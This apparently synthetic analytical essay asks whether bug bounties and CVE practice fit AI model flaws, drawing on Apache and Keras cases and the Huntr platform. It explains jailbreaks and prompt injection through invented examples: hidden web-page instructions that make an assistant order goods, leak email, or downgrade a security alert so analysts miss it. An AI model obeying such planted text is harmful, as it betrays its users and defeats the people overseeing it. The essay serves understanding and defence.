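# Whether bug bounties and vulnerability handling fit flaws in AI models

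## How software vulnerabilities are reported, rewarded and tracked

Vulnerability handling means finding weaknesses in software, telling the people who can repair them, and getting the repairs onto affected machines. Software companies, volunteers and governments have developed shared practices for this over more than three decades. Outsiders report weaknesses under published rules, some companies pay for the reports through bug bounties, and a public catalogue gives each weakness its own label. Developers of AI models, the trained networks inside chatbots and similar products, now use some of these practices for faults in a model's output and behaviour. People in software security and AI disagree about how well the borrowed practices fit such faults.

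The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a long-standing clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A programming mistake, a design decision or a bad setting can therefore create a vulnerability, and the policy need not be written down. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition, but other bodies define the word differently.

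### One vulnerability from report to patch

On 28 June 2017 Robert Święcki reported a fault in an optional password-checking module of the Apache HTTP Server, a free program that runs a large share of the world's websites. A browser logging in through this module sends a line of text containing pairs of keys and values, joined by equals signs. The server keeps a slot in memory for the value, but the module did not clear that slot between pairs. According to Apache, a visitor who sent a first key with no equals sign could crash the server or get back whatever the previous request had left in memory, possibly something confidential. The fault therefore allowed people to violate the implicit policy that one visitor should not read another's data.

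CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* defines the roles in coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Święcki was both the finder, who identifies the vulnerability, and the reporter, who notifies the vendor. CERT/CC notes that one person often does both. The vendor, which created or maintains the product, was the Apache Software Foundation. The deployers were the administrators who had to install the fix. There can also be a coordinator, who helps the others work together. A coordinator is most useful when a flaw affects many vendors or a vendor does not respond, while a case with one responsive vendor can proceed without one. CERT/CC has coordinated cases since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

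Apache's security team then had to triage the report, which means checking that the fault is real, judging how bad it is and deciding who should handle it. The team rated this one "important". On 11 July, thirteen days after the report, Apache released repaired versions and made the fault public. Waiting until then followed the main principle of coordinated disclosure, which is that the finder tells those who can repair a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. Earlier publication would have helped attackers while administrators had no repaired version to install. Thirteen days is quick, since another fault fixed in the same 2.2.34 release had been reported to the team in November 2015.

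Rowe (2017) sent the announcement, *CVE-2017-9788*, to a public security mailing list on 13 July. It said administrators could either upgrade or set the server to reject login lines in which the first pair had no equals sign. The announcement lists both options under "Mitigation", but Spring and colleagues distinguish mitigations from fixes. A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the vulnerable system, as the upgrade did. A mitigation, such as the rejection rule, leaves the vulnerable code in place and makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. Red Hat, which distributes Apache's server to its own customers, suggested another mitigation in its advisory, also titled *CVE-2017-9788*. Anyone who did not use this kind of login could choose not to load the module.

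### Labels, scores and scanners

"CVE-2017-9788" is the fault's identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, made up of a year and a serial number. MITRE, an American non-profit, leads the work but has delegated most of the numbering to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations allowed to assign identifiers and publish the matching records. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose remit fits best gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier. That CNA is often the vendor, and Apache assigned this one. Researchers, national response teams and bounty providers can also be CNAs.

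An identifier lets people confirm that they are talking about the same thing. Spring and colleagues place it in the middle of a hierarchy. The lowest level is an instance, which is one particular machine running a vulnerable product. The next level is the vulnerability itself, a specific fault in specific versions of the product, which is what a CVE identifier usually labels. Above that are categories such as those in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of weakness, each of which thousands of products might share.

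The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in the CVE records and adds details to many of them. NIST's *CVE-2017-9788 Detail* lists the Apache fault under two CWE types, exposure of sensitive information and improper input validation. The database has also been the best-known source of Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores, which rate technical severity from 0 to 10.

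Those scores are less exact than they look. INCIBE's *CVE-2017-9788* (2017), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same Apache fault 9.1, "critical", under version 3 of the scoring system and 6.4, "medium", under version 2. Red Hat warns its customers that its score for a component can differ from the NVD's, because the way a vendor builds the software affects the risk. So even for a well-understood memory fault in a single module, the severity rating depends partly on who assigns it and which method they use.

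Scanners make the labels useful to people who have never heard of the original report. A scanner is a program that identifies the software versions on an organisation's machines and looks them up in a database. In Spring and colleagues' example, a scanner that recognises Apache version 2.2.31 needs only a simple lookup to find that the server has CVE-2017-9788 and needs a patch. Rapid7's *Apache HTTPD* (2017) shows that the company, which sells scanning tools, added the fault to its database on 14 July, only a day after the CVE record appeared.

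Spring and colleagues argue that, as a result, organisations manage CVE identifiers more than they manage vulnerabilities. When US government rules require a civilian agency to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually read "known" as "in the NVD", which lists only vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers. A vulnerability without an identifier can easily be overlooked, and some never get one. For example, if an administrator leaves a sensitive directory open to every user, that machine is vulnerable, but the software has no fault to catalogue.

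The catalogue has grown, and so has the number of CNAs. Spring and colleagues counted about 120 CNAs in 2020, and a strategy paper from the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) puts the number at more than 460. CNAs gave out identifiers for about 1,500 vulnerabilities in 1999, the first year, and in 2026 they had published more than 67,000 by 18 September, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). The article attributes part of the recent growth to AI tools that find vulnerabilities. The NVD could not keep up, and NIST (2026) announced in April that it would add details only to the entries it ranks as most important and would no longer routinely add its own severity score where a CNA had already supplied one. Sending AI flaws through the same channels would add to this backlog.

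### Disclosure policies and bounties

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a vendor's published statement of how outsiders may report flaws and what they may expect in return. People often confuse it with a bug bounty, which offers payment. The CVE Program's list of common policy elements includes how the vendor takes in reports, how soon it will respond, how long the finder should keep the flaw private while the vendor works on a repair, and how the parties will settle a publication date. It includes payment only "if applicable". Many vendors have a policy but pay nothing, and instead thank the finder publicly, as Apache thanked Święcki.

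A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reports that meet its rules. Netscape ran an early one in 1995 for a test version of its web browser, and Mozilla and Google opened standing programmes in 2004 and 2010. Many vendors now hire a bounty platform, such as HackerOne, to receive and screen reports and handle payments. The vendor is still responsible for updating the product, according to HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

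One reason to pay people who find vulnerabilities is that they have other options. Spring and colleagues say a vulnerability may lack an identifier because the person who found it plans to sell it or use it in attacks. A bounty gives that person a lawful buyer. But the vendor has a budget for bounties and sets rules about which products and kinds of fault it will pay for. Whether a report describes a vulnerability, whether the vendor will pay for it and whether it gets a CVE identifier are separate decisions, often made by different people, so a refusal to pay does not show that nothing is wrong.

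### What the process takes for granted

The Apache case went smoothly because the product and version were identifiable, the owner could repair the product, others could reproduce the effect, vendors could separate the fix from the rest of the program, and users could install the fix. Ordinary software does not always meet these conditions either.

Product and version come first because every later step depends on them. A CVE record must identify at least one affected product, and Apache's entry lists each affected version. But a version number can mislead. In Debian's advisory on the fault, Lamb told users of Debian 7, a free operating system, that the repair was in a new package of Apache 2.2.22. Debian had added the fix to the old version instead of moving to Apache's 2.2.34, so a scanner that checked only Apache's version number would have wrongly reported the repaired package as vulnerable.

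The owner matters because a report is of little use to someone who cannot act on it. On 12 July 2017, the day after version 2.2.34 came out, Hanno Böck reported another memory fault to Apache. Apache fixed it in its current 2.4 line but never issued another 2.2 release, because it was about to stop supporting that line. People still running 2.2 could patch the source code themselves or move to 2.4. Ownership can also be unclear. In 2016, a clash between two uses of the same variable name caused trouble across web software. Apache treated the defect as belonging to other programs. It shipped a mitigation and gave the problem no severity rating.

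A vendor tries to reproduce the reported effect to tell a real report from a mistaken one, and later to confirm that the repair works. Anyone with an affected copy of Apache could send the malformed login line and see what came back. The result varied, because the leaked text depended on the previous request and the server sometimes crashed instead. But all these outcomes had the same cause, a slot that the module did not clear, and a programmer could identify it.

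That is also why Apache could make the module clear the slot without changing what the server did for honest visitors. CNAs also consider whether fixes are separable when they count vulnerabilities, so two problems that a vendor can fix independently should get two identifiers. Repairs sometimes have side effects. In version 2.2.32, Apache closed one vulnerability by tightening the way its server read incoming requests, but the tighter code contained a new one. This was also a specific fault in a specific piece of code, and it needed its own identifier and a repair in 2.2.34.

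Finally, someone has to install the fix. Scanners exist because this step is slow and often fails. Apache could publish a new version but could not install it on other people's servers, and several companies had to issue their own updates because their products included Apache's code. NIST's entry links to advisories from Oracle, Apple, Red Hat and others, including one from the security company Tenable with a 2019 number.

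### Terms for failures of AI models

The vocabulary for AI failures is newer and people use it loosely, so it helps to define the terms with an invented example, a supermarket's recipe assistant. The model is the trained network that turns a customer's question into an answer. The system is the product around it: the app, the recipe database, the shopping basket the model can fill, the output filters and the customer accounts. Spring and colleagues make a similar distinction for machine learning in general, between the algorithm (the mathematical procedure for training), the model that training produces, and a system that also includes the sensors that collect data and the tools that monitor the product in use.

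A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. If the supermarket doesn't want its assistant to give out cocktail recipes, a customer's wording that gets a martini recipe anyway is a jailbreak. It is a universal jailbreak if the same wording works across the whole range of requests that the supermarket forbids.

Prompt injection is the use of instructions to override a model's intended behaviour. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions. For example, a customer tells a supermarket's assistant to forget about cooking and write limericks, and it does. This is prompt injection even if the supermarket never banned limericks, because the customer has overridden the task it gave the model. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are hidden in material that the model reads on behalf of a user, who becomes the victim.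 For example, a customer asks the assistant to import a soup recipe from a stranger's web page, which contains a concealed line telling AI systems to order twelve lemons, and the assistant adds them to the customer's basket.

Harmful output is content that could hurt someone or that breaks the developer's rules, whatever caused it. A mild example, which involves no attacker, is an assistant insulting a customer who asks why a cake sank.

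A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system, so the term covers more than security vulnerabilities. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The assistant's tendency to follow a stranger's hidden instructions is a flaw, and the resulting delivery of twelve unwanted lemons is an incident.

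## What makes an AI failure a vulnerability

Under CERT/CC's definition, a system has a vulnerability if its behaviour allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A customer might talk a supermarket's recipe assistant into giving out a martini recipe against the supermarket's wishes. To decide whether the assistant has a vulnerability, someone has to say whose policy counts and whether a rule about what a model may write is a security policy at all.

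### Whose policy, and what makes it a security policy

The rest of CERT/CC's definition is broad. Its list of causes includes unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment, so a model can have a vulnerability even if every program around it works as its programmers intended.

In the Apache case, nobody had to write down that one visitor shouldn't read another's data, because practically everyone who runs a web server wants to prevent it. There is no such agreement about what a chatbot should refuse to write. A martini recipe breaks the supermarket's rules, but a cocktail assistant is supposed to provide one. Most model output therefore needs an explicit policy, which the vendor usually writes.

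Vendors already have a large say in what counts as a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's rules, as Spring and colleagues quoted them in 2020, everyone in the programme had to treat an issue as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one. An issue should also count if a numbering authority found that it violated the product's security policy, and might count if it merely had a negative impact. A vendor could therefore widen the term by declaring an issue a vulnerability, but it is less clear that a vendor can narrow the term by leaving its security policy unstated, since CERT/CC's definition includes implicit policies.

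People at CERT/CC have not been consistent about whether rules on content and conduct count as security policy. Spring and colleagues wrote that people don't usually treat a system's fidelity to a particular policy choice as a security question, and they left fairness, equity and stability out of their analysis. Five years later, Cullen (2025) wrote a CERT/CC vulnerability note about two jailbreaks, warning that a motivated attacker could use them for various malicious purposes. Several vendors changed their services in response. Getting past a model's refusals is first of all a breach of a content rule, so Cullen in effect treated such rules as security policy. The judgement can be unsettled even for a single product. Cullen recorded DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as "not affected" by one jailbreak and "unknown" for the other.

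*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, helps explain why this question is new by comparing chatbots with spell-checkers. Many people expect a chatbot to refuse to write an abusive letter, but nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct the spelling in one. On this reading, the main change is that the public now expects vendors to prevent more kinds of harm, and the dispute is over how much of that expectation a security policy should cover.

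### Vulnerability, flaw, hazard and incident

One way to avoid the dispute is to use a broader word. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a reporting form for AI failures, defines a "flaw" by taking CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability and broadening the policy it refers to beyond security. The martini recipe then clearly counts, whether or not it is a security matter. Somebody still has to decide what the policy is, and Longpre and colleagues accept that defining a reportable flaw involves normative choices about how AI should behave.

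FLARE-AI defines an incident as something that has already done harm or broken a policy, whereas CERT/CC uses the word for any violation of a security policy, including an attempted one. Suppose a stranger hides text in a web page telling a supermarket's AI assistant to order lemons, and the assistant reads the page but ignores the instruction. CERT/CC would call the attempt an incident, but FLARE-AI would not, because it did no harm and broke no policy. If the assistant gives a customer a recipe that makes her ill, with no attacker involved, that is an incident under FLARE-AI's definition but not under CERT/CC's.

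Hazard and vulnerability are harder to separate, since Longpre and colleagues define both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they give is that safety engineers commonly say "hazard", while security professionals say "vulnerability" when they talk about threats to software. In practice, the form sorts reports by whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. An assistant that sometimes leaves out a nut warning is a hazard. If a stranger's web page can make it leave out the warning, security professionals would call that a vulnerability.

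The form accepts all of these, but accepting a report doesn't commit anyone to treating it as a vulnerability. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, experts at CERT/CC and a related AI team review the reports they receive through FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure with vendors only if they think it's warranted.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines an AI vulnerability more broadly, as any weakness that someone could exploit to produce undesired effects, such as incorrect predictions. This definition leaves out the policy. Someone who got a photo app to mislabel a dog would have found a vulnerability, whether or not the app's owner cared. The definition may suit a catalogue of possible attacks, but it gives a security team little help in deciding what to repair.

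### The mechanism view and the outcome view

These definitions reflect two views of what is special about AI failures, both of which Piao and colleagues describe. On the mechanism view, AI failures are a class of their own because of how they arise. On the outcome view, a failure is a vulnerability if it violates a security property, such as the confidentiality of data, regardless of its cause.

The mechanism view starts from the fact that programmers write the instructions ordinary software follows, whereas a model follows probabilistic rules it has inferred from large amounts of data. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, call this a structural change and point out that a generative model's output can vary with the wording of the request, the documents the model retrieves, the conversation so far and the settings that control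 how randomly it picks words. Apache's module either cleared its slot in memory or didn't, but a model has no such clear line between a vulnerable state and a safe one.

The view's second premise is that the existing process depends on that line. If so, AI failures need their own categories and rules. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) acknowledge useful parallels with software but call machine-learning vulnerabilities "often fundamentally different". Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee likewise argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine learning's peculiarities require a specialised disclosure process.

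But the first premise is true of everything a model does. The same learned, probabilistic process produces both good soup recipes and dangerous ones, so knowing about the process isn't enough to identify which outputs are failures, let alone security failures. Models also differ from ordinary software less than they appear to. Spring and colleagues give the example of MD5, a mathematical procedure that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Researchers found ways to make two different files with the same fingerprint, so even a program that followed the procedure perfectly was vulnerable. The CVE catalogue has an entry for this weakness, although it comes from the procedure itself and not from a mistake in any particular program.

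The outcome view judges a flaw by whether it harms what security is meant to protect. On this view, the mechanism may affect how the vendor repairs the flaw, but not whether it is a vulnerability. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a search box, and a badly written program runs them and returns customer records. A prompt injection might get an assistant to reveal the same records. Piao and colleagues reason that the vendor should pay to fix both, since the customers lose the same thing. They think most vendors take this view, since most have no special rules for AI.

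The outcome view requires a list of the outcomes that matter. The traditional list is confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data and functions free from tampering) and availability (keeping the service running). Many of the AI harms that people complain about aren't on it. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues matched to AI vendors, although they warn that the database favours newsworthy events. Keeping the traditional list would exclude most of these harms, but expanding it to include any harm would turn every harmful mistake by a model into a vulnerability. Supporters of the outcome view therefore still have to explain which harms are security harms, which was the original question.

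Allahbakhsh and colleagues combine the two views. They accept that learned behaviour creates new routes for attackers, but they judge an attack's success by its results. Their test requires a feasible path for an attacker, a stated account of what that attacker can do, an observable behaviour and a violated "operational objective", such as a correct diagnosis or safe navigation. They say explicitly that not every model error meets this test. I think this test is better than either view alone, but only for an organisation that has written down what its system is for.

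### Six failures under both views

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. In those below, a failure is a vulnerability under the mechanism view if it comes from a model's learned behaviour, and under the outcome view if its outcome is on the traditional list.

**Some model files can run code when someone loads them**, so a person who opens a model downloaded from a stranger may run the stranger's program. On the outcome view this is plainly a vulnerability, because an attacker gains control of someone else's machine. On the mechanism view it isn't an AI failure, since the model's learned behaviour plays no part. This is a problem only if a vendor's AI programme takes the mechanism view literally and rejects the report. The ordinary software process can handle it, as Spring and colleagues say it already handles memory faults in machine-learning libraries.

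Both views count it as a vulnerability when an assistant leaks a user's email after reading a hostile message, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The attacker exploits the model's learned tendency to follow instructions wherever it finds them, and the user loses confidential data. Allahbakhsh and colleagues compare such cases to the "confused deputy", an old problem in software security in which an attacker tricks a privileged program into misusing its authority. Here the assistant is authorized to open the mailbox, so the attacker doesn't need the password. Even if the hostile message works only one time in ten, it still leaks data, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues would have the tester report the success rate.

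On the outcome view, a user who coaxes a chatbot into insulting him in his own session hasn't found a vulnerability, because he has seen nobody else's data and damaged nothing. The case also fits poorly with CERT/CC's informal definition of a vulnerability as something that lets an attacker do what they otherwise couldn't, since he could have typed the insults himself. On the mechanism view, it is a vulnerability, because he has defeated a safeguard that the model learned in training. Security teams that adopted this view would have to accept reports of every successful attempt to make a chatbot swear.

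**A user who gets serious help with a weapon** could be the gravest of the six cases, and the outcome view fits it poorly. The user asked for something and received it, the vendor's computers are intact, and any victims may never have used the product, so none of the three traditional properties has failed. The mechanism view counts the case as a vulnerability, but for the same reason it counts the rude text, so it can't explain why the weapon help matters enormously and the rude text hardly at all. CERT/CC's gloss does better, because the jailbreak has given an attacker a new ability if the help is real and the user couldn't have got it elsewhere. But the verdict then depends on what is available in libraries and online, which a triage team can't determine from the model's answer.

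Suppose a chatbot confidently tells a student that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1937. Under the mechanism view, this error is a vulnerability because it comes from the model's learned, probabilistic behaviour, and so is every other wrong answer the model gives. Under the outcome view, it is not a vulnerability. That seems right for the bridge but less comfortable for a false answer about the dose of a medicine, which could injure someone without any attacker. "Hazard" is a better word for that error. If a stranger planted the wrong dose in a page that the assistant consults, that would be an attack on the integrity of the answer, and the error would be a vulnerability under the outcome view even if the patient read the same words.

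**A hiring model that ranks one group lower.** This isn't a vulnerability under Spring and colleagues' definition, which excludes fairness, or under the outcome view, because the model has leaked nothing and nobody has tampered with it. Yet people lose jobs, and the ranking may violate an explicit policy, including the employer's own. Under the mechanism view it is a vulnerability, since the model learned the pattern from data. "Flaw" describes the case easily, but calling it a vulnerability doesn't make the usual tools work, because one rejected applicant proves little and an investigator has to compare many. Longpre and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of LinkedIn's talent search for bias by gender and race, which is closer to an audit than to a bug report.

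Only the leaked email is an AI vulnerability on both views. The outcome view is more usable across the other cases, mainly because it lets a security team reject reports of the insult and the bridge. But it fails seriously on the weapon, and a vendor can fix this only by adding a rule about dangerous content to its list of things to protect.

### The same behaviour in different deployments

The six cases also depend on what surrounds the model. Spring and colleagues argue that vulnerabilities arise where a system meets its environment, using an example from Householder, one of the group. Buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities until people invented aeroplanes, and they became vulnerable without changing. Similarly, a model's misreading of a stop sign with stickers on it was a curiosity until someone used such a model to drive a car.

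The same flaw in a model can give a stranger access to a user's data or money in one product but not in another. For example, a model may tend to obey instructions it finds in documents. In a plain chat window, a user who pastes in a web page and asks for a summary might get a limerick instead. If the same model has access to the user's email and payment card, a stranger who puts the right instruction on a web page may be able to read the user's email or spend their money.

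An attacker can make an AI assistant fail at the job a company gave it without stealing a password or breaking into a server. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks on a company's network. The assistant summarises alerts and recommends how seriously to take them. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant will later retrieve, and the assistant then downgrades a serious alert, so no analyst looks at it.

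One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, insists that the vulnerability is in the AI system, not the model, and that the organisation deploying the system should manage it. The respondent adds that a developer who sells access to its own model is also a deployer. This is right about the email assistant, where the deployer decides which accounts the model can reach. But many companies may build products on one model. If its susceptibility to hidden instructions counts as a vulnerability only once a company connects the model to something valuable, each company has to find and contain the same weakness separately.

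Deployment also makes little difference to the weapon case. A model that gives real help with a weapon is dangerous even in a chat window with no tools or accounts, because the user can act on the answer himself. But when a failure works through the system's access, a verdict can become outdated without any change to the model. In March, a triage team might rightly dismiss a report about hidden instructions because the recipe assistant can only answer users. If the supermarket connects the assistant to customers' baskets in April, the same report describes a vulnerability.

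## Bounties for the software around a model

AI products contain a lot of ordinary software. Programmers use shared libraries to train, store and load models and to connect them to users, and these libraries have the same kinds of fault as other programs. Huntr, a bounty platform, has specialised in such faults since 2023, and its rules are much like those for reporting bugs in a web server.

### From huntr.dev to Palo Alto Networks

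Adam Nygate founded the platform in 2020 as huntr.dev, to pay for reports of vulnerabilities in open-source software. By 2022 it was the world's fifth-largest CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), according to Protect AI, a company that sells security tools for machine learning. Protect AI bought the platform and relaunched it in August 2023 for AI and machine-learning software only.

The relaunch changed the targets more than the process. In its guide to the relaunch, Huntr said it would still reward "traditional software vulnerabilities" if they affected AI systems. It gave priority to faults that could directly let someone read or alter a model or its training data without permission, and it might multiply the bounty for these by up to ten. CodeNote's *Bug Bounty Programs in Open Source Projects* lists base bounties of about $900 to $1,500. Huntr was judging AI faults by the traditional outcomes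 of software security, since stealing a model is a loss of confidentiality and tampering with training data is a loss of integrity.

Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, bought Huntr in July 2025. Huntr has since closed its open-source programme. It stopped taking new reports on 30 June 2026 and froze the remaining ones on 31 July. It pays nothing for reports it had not finished processing and keeps them private. A separate programme for model files is still open.

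### How the open-source programme worked

Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* set out four steps for a report. The researcher first submitted it through a private form, and only the researcher, Huntr's administrators and the project's maintainers could read it. Maintainers, often a few volunteers, look after an open-source project.

Huntr then invited the maintainer to confirm or reject the report. If the maintainer did not reply, Huntr's staff would decide within 45 days. The guidelines gave no shorter deadline for reports of high or critical severity. A maintainer's silence could count against the researcher, because staff would mark a report as merely "informative" if it had no clear real-world effect and the maintainer had not taken part.

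A valid report earned the researcher a bounty and, where applicable, a CVE identifier. Huntr generally respected a maintainer's wish not to have an identifier issued, but it could overrule the maintainer if the flaw put a large number of users at serious risk. The third step was the repair. Huntr paid a bounty to a maintainer who fixed the flaw, and could also pay a researcher whose patch the maintainer accepted. Unlike most bounty programmes, many open-source projects have no company behind them that already pays programmers.

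Huntr automatically published the report and any CVE record 90 days after the researcher submitted the report, even if no one had written a repair. Maintainers could ask for longer. Apache, by contrast, had disclosed its memory fault when the repaired version was ready.

The reported faults were mostly familiar. Ayala and Garcia, in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, collected 6,427 Huntr reports from before and after the relaunch. The most common type in AI projects, at 11.3%, was path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside the folder it is supposed to use. Poor access control came next, and web programmers have dealt with both for decades.

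Reviews of the AI reports took 85.7 days on average, almost twice the 45 days in the guidelines. Maintainers had fixed only 50.5% of the AI vulnerabilities with a severity rating, compared with 99.7% of the vulnerabilities in other software. Ayala and Garcia take the lower fix rate as a sign that AI software is harder to patch, but their comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The non-AI reports date from before October 2023, and Huntr still said at its relaunch that it wanted to be able to publish reports when maintainers didn't respond. The older published reports may therefore disproportionately involve maintainers who cooperated.

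Huntr says that a major reason for closing the programme was to spare maintainers triage work. The Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* says that Apache no longer accepts reports from the platform because it received too many poor ones, often written with AI tools.

### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. To use them, a program also needs the model's architecture, which specifies what calculations to perform with the weights and in what order. Many file formats store both, so that a user can restore the whole model with one command.

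*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how popular libraries load models. Some use pickle, a standard way to save objects in Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and Python follows them when someone loads the file. Whoever made the file can include other instructions, such as one to copy the user's passwords.

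Other formats describe the architecture as plain data. Although data doesn't run by itself, these files can still be dangerous because the library has to turn the description back into working code. If the library lets the file name any function on the computer, whoever wrote the file can choose a harmful one. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how much a library allows a file to specify, whatever the format.

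Restricting what a model file can contain has drawbacks. ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, mostly limits them to a fixed set of mathematical operations. That makes this kind of attack unlikely, but some models can't be expressed in those operations. Another option is to share only the weights, but then the user must get the architecture's code from somewhere else and decide whether to trust it.

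The risk is practical because people routinely download models made by strangers. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing them, hosts more than 2.1 million. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research that found 91 malicious models there in three months of monitoring.

### Payment for flaws in model files

Huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* offers up to $3,000 for a flaw in how a format stores a model, or up to $1,500 if the format is pickle. Huntr doesn't explain the lower price, but it is already well known that pickle files can run code, so another demonstration adds less. The programme covers harmful code that runs during loading and backdoors, malicious functions deliberately hidden inside a model. Huntr aims to review reports within 45 days and admits that its pricing is subjective.

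The programme does not promise a CVE identifier or a publication date, and the only reason given is that it is still in beta testing. Assigning an identifier can also be difficult in practice, because a CVE record needs an affected product. When a library fails to enforce its own restrictions, the library is that product. But a backdoored model may load exactly as the library's programmers intended, in which case there is no faulty version of the library to list, and the remedy is to delete the file.

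Palo Alto Networks can use such a report anyway. Its *Reporting New Threats* explains that findings from Huntr's researchers feed the company's commercial scanner for model files. Under Huntr's *Participation Terms*, researchers assign the rights in their reports to the company and agree not to disclose them to any third party, while the company may share them as it sees fit. Coordinated disclosure also involves secrecy, but only until an agreed date. Without a publication date, a researcher who sells a report to Huntr can't be sure that people who don't buy the scanner will ever learn of the flaw.

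### CVE-2025-1550 from report to fix

Keras is a widely used open-source library for building and running models, and Google is listed as its vendor. Its current file format describes a model's architecture as data. Keras also has a setting called safe mode, on by default, meant to block one known way of hiding code in a model.

Gabriele Digregorio, a researcher at the Polytechnic University of Milan, found that a specially made model file could run any code an attacker chose, even with Keras's safe mode on. Keras wasn't strict enough about which functions a file could name. He reported this privately to Google's open-source security team. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows that Google reserved the identifier CVE-2025-1550 on 21 February 2025 and published the record, with a link to the fix, on 11 March. The fixed version of Keras accepts functions only from a short list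 of trusted sources.

The record credits only Digregorio, but Akçam also found the flaw, and describes in *Inside CVE-2025-1550* doing so while working on Huntr's model file programme. Huntr claims in its introduction to the article that this happened before Google filed the CVE. Independent discovery is common in software security, which is one reason not to keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

As with the Apache fault, the severity depends on who scored it. Google gave it 7.3, "high", and the NVD gave it 9.8, "critical". They used different versions of CVSS and described the attack differently. Google scored it as an attack that requires the victim to load the file. The NVD scored it as a network attack that requires no action from the victim, which is hard to reconcile with a flaw that does nothing until somebody opens a model.

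### How well the Keras case fits

The Keras case meets, at least roughly, all five conditions that helped the Apache case go smoothly. The affected product is clear, and the affected versions are almost clear. The CVE record lists Keras 3.0.0 up to but not including 3.8.0, but Digregorio and colleagues say the stricter checks arrived in 3.9. If they are right, a scanner that relies on the record will wrongly pass a machine running 3.8. This is a clerical problem, like the one caused by Debian's repaired copy of Apache, and can be fixed by editing the record.

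The flaw had a clear owner and was easy to reproduce. Google received the report, issued the identifier and linked to a repair in the library's public code. Anyone with an affected copy could load the test file and watch the code run. The attack succeeds before the model answers, so any variation in its answers between attempts did not affect the result.

The repair was separable too, since the programmers changed how Keras reads files and did not have to retrain any models. But Digregorio and colleagues soon found a way around it using Keras's own functions, which were on the trusted list, and a researcher at the security company JFrog independently reported part of the same problem. Google assigned two more identifiers, CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906, and the Keras programmers tightened the checks again. Apache's 2.2.32 release had likewise fixed one flaw and introduced another. In Keras,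 though, the difficulty is built into the design, because a format flexible enough to describe almost any model gives an attacker many options.

Users can install the new version, but many are slow to do so. After Keras 3.9 came out, several releases from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most of the newer ones. Those old releases fall outside the range listed for CVE-2025-1550, so the figures don't measure exposure to this flaw. But they suggest that researchers often keep an old version so their existing work keeps running.

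Scanners on model-sharing sites can help users who haven't updated, because they inspect the model file instead of the library's version number, but they are less dependable than a version lookup. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their test attacks several weeks after the CVEs became public. Protect AI's scanner caught the file for CVE-2025-1550, and JFrog's missed it. Two attacks on Skops, another library for saving models, received an overall "Safe" label because none of the scanners supported its format.

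### Vulnerability or documented behaviour

Some library developers warn that loading an untrusted model can run code. TensorFlow's developers give this warning about their own standard format, and Keras's give it about loading with safe mode off. If a user ignores the warning and code runs, that is arguably not a vulnerability, because the developers never promised that loading such a model was safe. Huntr's open-source programme mostly agreed. Under its guidelines, staff would probably mark a report as informational if it showed only that a library on the user's own computer could load pickle files. The guidelines made an exception for server software that let remote users upload such files, since an attacker could then run code on someone else's machine.

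The position is less clear when safe mode is on, and Google changed its mind about it. Digregorio and colleagues reported a third problem, which was that Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting when a user loaded a model in the library's older file format. Google's security team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary. It argued that no setting in Python can make untrusted models safe to load, because "models are code". On that reasoning, someone who loads a stranger's model has chosen to run a stranger's program and accepted the risk.

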